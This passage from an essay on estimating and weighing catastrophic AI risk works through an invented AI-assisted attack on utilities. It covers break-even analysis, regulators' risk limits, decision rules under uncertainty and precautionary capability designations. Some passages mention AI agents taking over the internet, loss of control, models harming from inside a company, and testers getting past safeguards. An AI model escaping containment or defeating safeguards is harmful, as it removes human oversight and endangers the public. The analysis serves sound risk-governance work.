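Here X is the disaster, and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is.

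Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in a million, is 99% sure of the argument behind it, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would only lower the total to about 10 in a million. The analyst would do better to have other people look for flaws in the argument, because raising confidence in it from 99% to 99.9% would cut the total to about two in a million.

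Model error matters less when the calculated risk is already high. In the utility case, if there is a 10% chance that the pathway is badly wrong and the true rate would then be 0.5 attacks a year, the overall rate rises from 0.12 to about 0.16. The correction matters most when a developer claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and it gives readers a reason to distrust such a claim if it rests on a single argument.

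But the formula needs two more numbers, which are usually guesses because nobody can look up how often arguments about AI risk turn out to be flawed, or how likely severe harm is when they are.

### The case against numbers

Some critics think this shows that the whole approach is flawed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

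Insurers estimate the probability of a car accident from past accidents. Forecasters can use the same method only when they have a reference class of similar events, and some think extinction by AI is too unlike anything in history to have one. The extinction of other animals, for example, doesn't help predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can instead rely on a theory. Nobody has observed a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they know how the size of asteroids relates to how often they hit the Earth. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

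That leaves the personal judgment of people with good forecasting records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past scores can't settle who is right, because those scores barely measure skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score.

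They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for dismissing an event that happens than for overestimating the chance of one that doesn't. If governments restrict AI on the basis of these estimates, they should be able to justify the estimates to the people who lose out.

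This is a strong argument against treating a single extinction estimate as a measurement, but a weaker one against estimating the probability of the utility attack. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies. The steps of the attack also have reference classes, since criminals break into networks every week, security firms count the attempts, and researchers can test whether a model helps people of known skill. If a forecaster is consistently wrong about intrusions, others will be able to tell within a year or two.

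But the objection still applies to the last step, because there is plenty of evidence about how often criminals get into networks and very little about how often an intrusion at a utility causes a severe outage. Most of the uncertainty in the total also comes from that last step. Breaking a pathway into steps confines the guesswork to a smaller question that engineers and hospital managers can help answer.

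### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability can also hide how much of it rests on evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends reporting two other numbers, which he calls Belief and Plausibility.

He illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. If someone asked you for a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of the sides you have seen that have a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes entirely from the three sides you haven't seen. If you turned those over, both numbers would equal the ordinary probability.

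For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and counting the rest as ignorance. This can reveal a disagreement between two experts who both say 25%. Suppose one assigns 0.25 to the evidence for a catastrophe, 0.75 to the evidence against it and 0 to ignorance, while the other assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In both cases a quarter of the evidence favours a catastrophe, but the second expert has almost no evidence, which a policymaker who heard only "25%" wouldn't know.

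People with the same Belief can also give very different probabilities. In one study that Lohn discusses, a group worried about AI gave a probability of extinction 250 times as high as a group of sceptics did. He shows that both groups could have had exactly the same Belief, agreeing on the evidence for catastrophe and disagreeing only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown.

The method also has problems, several of which Lohn admits. The inputs are still subjective, and experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. Different rules for combining two experts' answers can also give quite different results. In one of his examples, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, while the other's figures are 20% and 80%. One rule gives a Plausibility of about 4%, while another, which treats their disagreement as ignorance,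 gives 32%. Because Plausibility is high whenever evidence is scarce, relying on it alone would have the same drawback as strict falsificationism.

Belief and Plausibility therefore seem more useful for describing an estimate than for replacing it. In the utility case, a developer could report the rate of 0.12 and add that the estimated chance of getting into the network is based on many real cases, while little is known about the chance of keeping the service down.

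### Keeping storytellers and estimators apart

The people who invent a scenario are poorly placed to judge how likely it is, because they have worked to make it convincing. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose giving the two jobs to different people. One group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

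Carpenter and colleagues argue that the two groups should stay independent. Separation lets the writers be imaginative without committing anyone to act on what they imagine. If the writers also had to defend a probability, they might leave out anything that seemed far-fetched, and the list would shrink to disasters that resemble past ones. Underwriters might also start to believe stories they had helped to write.

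For the utility attack, the developer's security staff could write the pathway and ask utility underwriters, who have no stake in the story, to estimate its probability. The underwriters would know what past outages cost and how long they lasted, but they would probably know no more than anyone else about what next year's models could do. A detailed account might still make the attack seem more likely to them than it is.

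### Checking a model of something that hasn't happened

An insurer can compare its flood model with records of past floods. Nobody can show that a model of catastrophic AI risk is accurate without comparing it with real outcomes, but such models are built to help prevent those outcomes. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop at which 22 experts discussed how to validate these models and did not find a solution.

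The participants suggested some partial checks. An assessor can vary each input and see whether the conclusion still holds. Several teams can also model the same danger in different ways. If they disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, a developer can use that shared finding without trusting the damage estimates. Assessors can also list their assumptions and revise the model when one fails, instead of waiting for a scheduled review. None of these checks would reveal a mistake that every team had made. Using language models as experts increases that risk, because they may share the blind spots of the systems being assessed.

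Trials and incident records can test parts of a model. In the utility case, the estimates imply about 12 successful intrusions a year with AI and 4 without it. Criminals would reach the control systems about 2.4 times a year with AI and 0.4 times without it. If utilities reported these events reliably, a few years of records would show which set of numbers was more accurate.

The chance of keeping the service down is much harder to check. If it is 5%, investigators would need about 60 cases in which criminals had reached the control systems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe outage. At 2.4 cases a year, that would take about 25 years.

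## Weighing a small chance of a very large harm

Whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends on both how often severe attacks happen and how much damage each one does. A few attacks might do far more damage than the rest. Statisticians call such rare, extreme outcomes the tail.

### Expected loss and the break-even point

The usual way to combine frequency and damage is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. In the invented utility case, AI adds 0.10 severe attacks a year. If each attack costs $5 billion (all costs in this example are also invented), the expected loss from AI is 0.10 × $5 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.

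Now suppose one severe attack in 100 costs $500 billion instead, perhaps because the outage spreads to neighbouring regions and lasts for months. The average cost of an attack rises to 0.99 × $5 billion + 0.01 × $500 billion, or $9.95 billion, and the expected loss roughly doubles to about $1 billion a year. About half of that comes from the $500 billion attacks, which AI would cause only about once in a thousand years.

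A developer is considering a safeguard that costs $0.4 billion a year and removes 60% of the added risk. If no attack is ever extreme, the safeguard prevents $0.3 billion of damage a year and isn't worth buying on these terms. If one attack in 100 is extreme, it prevents about $0.6 billion and is worth buying. The break-even point lies where the damage prevented equals the cost:

0.6 × 0.10 × (5 + 495q) = 0.4

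Here q is the chance that a severe attack is extreme, and the amounts are in billions of dollars. The solution is q ≈ 0.0034, or about 1 in 300.

Finding this point is much easier than estimating the chance of an extreme attack. Three engineers might put that chance at 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 200. Their estimates span a factor of ten, but all three support buying the safeguard because they are above 1 in 300. A historical record could hardly settle whether the true chance is above that threshold. By the rule of three, the assessor would need 900 severe attacks without an extreme one to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 300, which would take 7,500 years at 0.12 severe attacks a year. An engineer who knows how many utilities share the same equipment and how many spare parts exist may still be able to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 300.

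The break-even point is only as good as the other inputs, so it helps to recalculate it with different ones.

| Change to the example | The safeguard pays if the chance of an extreme attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 300 |
| The safeguard removes only 30% of the added risk | 1 in 60 |
| AI adds only 0.05 attacks a year | 1 in 60 |
| An extreme attack costs $5 trillion | 1 in 3,000 |
| AI adds 0.14 attacks a year | Any chance, including zero |

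The last row matters because the estimated rate of attacks with AI ranged from about 0.02 to 0.8 a year. If AI adds more than about 0.13 attacks a year, the harm from ordinary attacks is enough to justify the safeguard, and the assessor doesn't need to settle the small chance of a very large one.

### How other industries limit risk

If risks are judged only by expected loss, a large enough benefit can justify any danger. Regulators in many industries therefore also set a level of risk that they won't normally accept, whatever the benefits.

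*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Great Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out an activity in the "unacceptable" region unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow the activity. In the "tolerable" region, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the "broadly acceptable" region, HSE usually asks for nothing more. For a member of the public, the tolerable region covers annual chances of death from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000.

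For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE uses a frequency-number curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often an accident kills N people or more. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require the curve to stay below it. HSE gives one point on such a limit. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if officials expect it more often than once in 5,000 years.

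This figure came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable, so the figure reflects a political judgment about one place. HSE says it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, and describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Officials later estimated that about 50 of Britain's 1,400 or so major hazard sites exceeded the figure. According to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers those sites, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reductions when the only concern was the number of people who might die together.

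The 50 deaths in HSE's limit happen to match the figure in California's law, but the limit is for one site, while the invented rate of attacks on utilities covers a whole country. If one in ten of the added attacks killed 50 people, AI would cause such an attack 0.01 times a year across the country, 50 times as often as HSE would tolerate at one site. Divided among 100 utilities, the added risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year at each, half the limit. The assessor therefore has to decide whether to treat the utility or the model as the "site". The model seems the better choice, because one developer controls it and it can affect every utility at once.

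American reactor regulators started from the risk to people living nearby. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the two goals the commission adopted in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Engineers can't easily design a pump to meet such a goal, so officials also used simpler targets, including less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per reactor each year. Another guideline was to keep the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material below 1 in 1 million. Staff spent years trying to define a large release but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter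 than the goals it was meant to serve.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission never made its safety goals the sole basis for licensing a plant. It also left sabotage out of the 1983 version because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. It said it would keep that risk very low by other means. Attacks on utilities are also deliberate, so a numerical limit for AI misuse would have to cover the kind of danger that the Commission thought it couldn't measure.

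### Extra weight for large accidents

Some regulators treat one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit on the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely. If regulators cared only about the expected number of deaths, ten times less likely would be enough.

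American advisers proposed a milder version in 1980. They would have raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths at once counted as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. In Britain, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says officials should consider that many people could die "in one go" when deciding whether a precaution is too expensive.

A very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community's ability to recover, and ordinary death counts leave out that damage. Giving large accidents extra weight is a crude way to include it. But a regulator who followed the American proposal strictly would let nearly 4,000 people die in separate accidents to prevent one that killed 1,000, which would be hard to justify to the families of those 4,000. It seems better to estimate the additional damage directly where possible. In the utility case, raising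 the financial losses to the power of 1.2 would move the break-even point from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 750.

The highest "acceptable" chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 1 million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator that copied another industry's number would have to explain why it chose that industry.

### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

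AI developers have mostly avoided such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance, because the framework never stated how much risk the company would accept. The evaluation recommended setting a maximum for each type of risk, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggest how to use such a maximum in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A regulator, or the company if no regulator does, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model the pathways to harm and work out what level of capability would push the risk over the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to train or release a model.

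In the utility case, suppose a regulator allows AI to add 0.07 severe attacks a year. With the 0.02 that would happen anyway, the limit is 0.09 a year. Given 40 attempts a year, a 0.3 chance of getting into the network and a 0.05 chance of keeping the service down, the total reaches that limit when the chance of getting from the network to the control systems is 0.15. Without AI that chance is 0.10, so a model would reach the threshold if it raised the chance by half. Testers could look for the cyber-range performance that corresponds to that increase.

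Koessler and colleagues chose this indirect route because estimates of risk are still unreliable, and a company can measure what a model does far more easily than how many people it might kill. The threshold still depends on an unreliable estimate, though. If the chance of keeping the service down were 0.25 instead of 0.05, the same threshold would let AI add 0.35 attacks a year, five times the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore want limits to inform thresholds without determining them. A company could also use the limit as a second check and be required, for instance, to notify its board or the regulator whenever a risk estimate exceeded it.

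Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of a pathway to harm, which would make the total harder to manipulate. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits, since the public bears much of the risk.

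Setting a separate limit for each pathway can also allow a large total risk, because the small risks add up. American regulators once limited the risk from rocket launches to 30 in 1 million each for debris, toxic release and blast, but later replaced these with one limit of 100 in 1 million for all three together. An AI developer that keeps adding pathways to its list would similarly have to make each limit stricter or set one for the total.

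### Rules for when nobody trusts the probabilities

Daniel Farber, a law professor, argues that cost-benefit analysis works worst for possible catastrophes, such as runaway AI, whose probability nobody can state with confidence. Leaving them out can badly skew the result, but including them requires an estimate of that probability.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, distinguishes degrees of ignorance in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). A regulator may know that the risk of a catastrophe is 2%, may know only that it lies between 1% and 10%, or may be unable to assign any probability. Economists call the last situation Knightian uncertainty, and several decision rules avoid probabilities because regulators can face it.

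Maximin, the simplest rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, it gives an absurd answer in the utility case. Criminals can attack without AI, so a $500 billion attack could happen whatever the developer does. The safeguard makes that attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the worst possible year costs $500 billion without the safeguard and $500.4 billion with it. A developer following maximin would therefore skip the safeguard to save $0.4 billion.

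The rule makes more sense if nobody knows the chance that a severe attack is extreme. Suppose this chance is either zero or 1 in 10, with no way to say which is more likely. The developer has a third option, withholding the model, which removes all the risk that AI adds but loses benefits worth $2 billion a year. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each option in billions of dollars.

| Option | No severe attack is extreme | One in ten is extreme | Largest regret |
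|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Release with the safeguard | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Withhold the model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Under maximin, the developer withholds the model, because withholding has the lowest worst-case cost of the three options, at $2.0 billion. Maximin gives no weight to the possibility that extreme attacks never happen, in which case withholding the model wastes $1.5 billion a year.

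Minimax regret takes account of both mistakes. Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here means releasing the model with the safeguard. Minimising expected loss leads to the same choice if the chance of harm is 1 in 100. It would lead to withholding the model only if the chance were above about 1 in 14.

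Maximin and minimax regret avoid assigning probabilities, but the assessor still has to guess which possibilities to list, and the result depends on that list. If the worst chance on the list were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10, releasing the model with the safeguard would have the smallest worst-case loss, so the developer would release it even under maximin. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can also change which of the other options ranks best.

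Sunstein's own proposal, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is less mechanical. It supports taking precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and politicians may delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Regulators may also be unable to assign probabilities. In the utility case, this argument supports buying the safeguard even if experts can't agree on how likely the worst outcomes are, but it doesn't settle whether to go further and withhold the model.

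In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) concludes that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds the rule more attractive under some conditions, including when an outcome is so terrible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify eliminating it anyway, and under Knightian uncertainty, when probabilities can't be assigned to the outcomes. But he also warns that the rule ignores the small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit that a new technology may offer.

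A developer facing the utility attack probably doesn't need maximin. Engineers may not know the chance of an extreme attack, but they know something about it, and a rough range is often enough to show whether it is above or below the break-even point. The case for maximin is stronger for loss of control over AI, where experts can't agree even on a range.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

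The example has only one extreme outcome. Real losses could be any size, so the total expected loss depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely.

Suppose a $50 billion attack is a tenth as likely as a $5 billion one, a $500 billion attack is a tenth as likely again, and so on. Each size then adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as the assessor includes larger attacks. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the chance of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times rarer instead, each size would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the assessor could ignore the largest attacks.

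In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how a small chance of a very large harm can dominate an estimate of expected loss. Scientists have limited data about how much the Earth will warm, so their estimates have a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme warming falls slowly as the temperature rises. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption about welfare, that each further loss hurts people more as they get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He said that in practice an economist has to put some limit on how bad the worst outcome is, but the answer may then depend mostly on that limit.

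William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It assumes that society would give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of losing all consumption, and people don't behave that way about asteroids or other remote dangers. When Nordhaus tested severe assumptions in his own model, catastrophe occurred only if several of them were true at once and governments did nothing in response. He accepted Weitzman's finding that the choice of probability distribution can decide the result, but he thought ordinary analysis still worked for a wide range of cases.

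An AI assessor should check whether the largest outcomes account for most of the total expected harm. In the utility case, the damage has a limit that an assessor can estimate and defend, since a regional outage can't cost more than the economy that depends on the region. The harm from human extinction has no agreed limit, and two analysts who differ only in how they value future generations can get totals that differ by a factor of millions.

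### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, judging risks by expected loss can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of something vast outweighs any ordinary consideration. Suppose a stranger says he will use magic to torture a trillion trillion people unless you give him your wallet. You are almost certain he is lying. But however small a probability you give his story, he can name enough victims that the expected harm exceeds the value of the wallet.

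The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Expected value is a good guide to gambles that a person can repeat until the wins and losses average out. Nobody lives long enough for bets with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of winning to average out, so someone who keeps accepting them will almost certainly lose. Monton put his cut-off at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon had suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, which most men of that age ignore.

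Whether a risk falls below any cut-off depends on how people divide it up. If AI has a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing an extreme attack each year, the risk is above Buffon's cut-off, but the same risk is about 1 in 1 million per day, which is far below it. A company could bring a danger below the cut-off without reducing it, by assessing it daily or by splitting one pathway into thousands of narrower ones.

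Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. A very slightly lower chance of saving a great many lives seems better than saving one life for certain. The same trade can be repeated, each time lowering the chance very slightly and increasing the number of lives. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves things better, then a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that at some step no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny drop in probability, or that a series of improvements can leave things worse.

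Wilkinson also shows that some ways of rejecting fanaticism make today's choices depend on facts those choices can't affect, such as how well people lived in an ancient civilisation. A person deciding where to give money might then need to study archaeology. He claims only that the alternatives to fanaticism are harder to accept, not that fanaticism feels right.

Very little of this disagreement affects the utility attack. At the break-even point, the probability that AI causes an extreme attack is about 1 in 3,000 a year. That is higher than the 1 in 5,000 a year at which HSE calls the risk of an accident with 50 deaths intolerable. People also insure their houses against rarer events, and neither practice is usually considered fanatical.

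At 1 in 1 trillion, the same safeguard would pay for itself only if an extreme attack cost more than ten million times the world economy's yearly output. A developer could justify buying it on those grounds only by placing enormous value on something other than present-day losses, such as all future generations. The developer would also have little reason to trust the figure, because the chance of an error in the argument behind it would be far greater than 1 in 1 trillion.

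People often overlook differences in probability when an outcome frightens them, as Sunstein (2002) describes in *Probability Neglect*. In one experiment, people would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only about $10 to avoid a 99% chance. An assessor who reports a "small but real" risk of catastrophe therefore gives readers almost no help, because the phrase could mean about 1 in 300 or less than 1 in 1 trillion, and those probabilities call for different decisions.

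### Extinction on one side of the sum

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects to the way such warnings shape policy. Once human extinction is on one side of a calculation, it argues, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable". The article recommends that analysts examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequences separately, because the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. It cites the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere as a good example of this approach.

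Precautions should depend on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of losing everyone in a city justifies stronger precautions than a 1% chance of losing a wallet, so the objection goes too far in implying that only probability matters. But it is correct that an outcome's severity doesn't make it more likely. The objection is strongest against claims with no stated probability, because a reader can't tell whether the person making them has 10% or one in a billion in mind.

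The main reply is that some harms are irreversible. A company that loses $5 billion in an attack can repair the damage and improve its defences, and regulators can learn from the failure. But if humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, nobody can correct the mistake. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable when the evidence will arrive in time to use it. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, therefore recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has such an option until it publishes the weights.

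Beth Barnes, who runs METR, makes a version of the argument that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) quotes her saying that it is "not worth imposing whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A person who rejects fanaticism can accept this calculation, because 1% is far above any cut-off that Monton or Buffon proposed.

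Barnes is comparing faster benefits with slower ones, and delay also leads to deaths. Suppose that postponing advanced AI by a year would lead to 1 million deaths because medical advances would arrive later (an invented figure). With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks the danger is 1% and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it should favour the delay. It should be opposed by anyone who thinks the danger is one in a million, or that rivals would carry on regardless. Including extinction in the calculation doesn't justify every precaution, as long as the calculation also requires an estimate of how much the precaution would reduce the risk.

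That number is hard to estimate because experts disagree about whether extinction from AI is even plausible, and there is even less evidence on how much a delay would help. People can still use the calculation to see what they would have to believe to support each choice.

### The harm that safeguards do

Caution can create risks too, though much of the argument for precaution assumes that the cautious option is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strongest form of the principle, which requires people who create a risk to show that it is harmless. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids creating risks would forbid every available choice.

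Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan is an example. Power companies replaced much of the lost electricity by burning coal. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The closures also removed a small risk of a very large accident, and their supporters may have thought this justified the harm from pollution. But the deaths from pollution were easy to overlook, because no single event caused them.

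AI safeguards can do harm in similar ways. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the abilities that might help someone make a biological weapon could also help researchers find new treatments. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may also stop a vaccine researcher, and a cyber safeguard can hinder a utility's own engineers.

The calculation should include those losses. In the utility case, the safeguard prevents 0.06 severe attacks a year. Suppose it also stops utilities from using the model to find their own weaknesses, and that this use would have prevented 0.02 attacks a year. The net reduction is then 0.04, and the break-even point moves from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 100. At the assumed tail chance of 1 in 100, the safeguard's benefits, which had clearly exceeded its costs, now only just cover them. If the safeguard also delays medical research by an amount worth $0.1 billion a year,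 the break-even point rises to about 1 in 66, and the costs exceed the benefits.

The developer could change the safeguard to give engineers at verified utilities access to the features it blocks for everyone else. The engineers could then still prevent the 0.02 attacks. Even with the medical delay, the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 150, and the safeguard would again be worth buying.

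## Choosing safeguards before the evidence is settled

A developer can decide that a safeguard is worth buying while its engineers still disagree about how likely a severe attack is. It could also pay for a study, withhold the model from most users, or stop training it. These responses need different amounts of evidence because an unnecessary study wastes a few salaries, while a company that halts training unnecessarily could lose its place in the market.

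### Five responses, from a study to a halt

The table lists the responses from mildest to strongest, with an example of each from the invented utility case.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Utility attack |
|---|---|---|
| Study the pathway | A step has no known mechanism, but someone can say what evidence would supply one. | Ask engineers whether one intrusion could disable several utilities. |
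| Track it with tests | Every step has a mechanism, and a model might help with one of them within the planning period. | Try each new model on a copy of a utility's network. |
| Add reversible safeguards | Tests can't rule out significant help, and the safeguard's expected benefit exceeds its cost. | Block help with control systems for everyone except verified utilities. |
| Restrict release | The model clearly gives the help, and testers keep getting past the safeguards. | Offer the model only to vetted defenders. |
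| Halt training or use | The model could cause severe harm from inside the company, and the company can't yet contain it. | Stop the training run until the model has no route to outside networks. |

A pathway moves up the ladder when someone supplies a missing mechanism, when a trial finds uplift at a step that usually stops attackers, or when testers defeat a safeguard. It moves down when engineers show that a step wouldn't work, when utilities fix the weakness, or when a trial large enough to detect a worrying effect doesn't find one. A year without attacks is only weak evidence that a pathway is harmless if the safeguard was on during that time. If a rival releases a similar model, a restriction may become less useful even though the pathway is no less dangerous.

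It seems reasonable to ask for less evidence before adding a reversible safeguard than before removing one, because a company can later switch off an unnecessary filter but can't undo an attack. This argument is weaker for halting development, since a company that stops for a year may never catch up. For open-weight models, the company has to do most of the work of assessing the evidence and choosing safeguards before publication.

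### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because the evidence can't rule that out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which requires stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could significantly help novices with such weapons, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people using Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

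OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as "High" in biology and added the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's Astra model is the most serious case. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. While Astra's level was still uncertain, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet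 stricter security rules and set up monitoring of everything it did as an agent.

OpenAI then spent 25 days gathering evidence. Astra got a perfect score on an existing test of attacks on known flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

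Two days later, OpenAI released the model. Its framework doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. The company limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

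### Designations that nobody tests

OpenAI could settle the Astra question within a month, but trials in biology take much longer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published evidence that settles whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had crossed its threshold.

The best later evidence is Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift from mid-2025 models. The trial was too small to settle whether the designations were false alarms.

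Once safeguards are in place, a company has little reason to run a better trial on an old model. Newer models are more capable, so a reassuring result for the old one wouldn't justify removing their safeguards. A provisional decision can therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The company also loses a chance to check its own tests. If a large trial showed that Opus 4 gave novices almost no help, Anthropic would learn that its tests had produced a warning at least one model generation early, which would help it interpret the next warning. If the trial showed that the model helped novices a lot, the company might conclude that it should have acted sooner.

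A developer could name the test that would settle each designation and set a date for it. If the date passes without a test, a senior person should have to renew the designation and write down why. The designation shouldn't lapse automatically, because then a developer could drop an inconvenient safeguard by never running the test.

### If-then commitments

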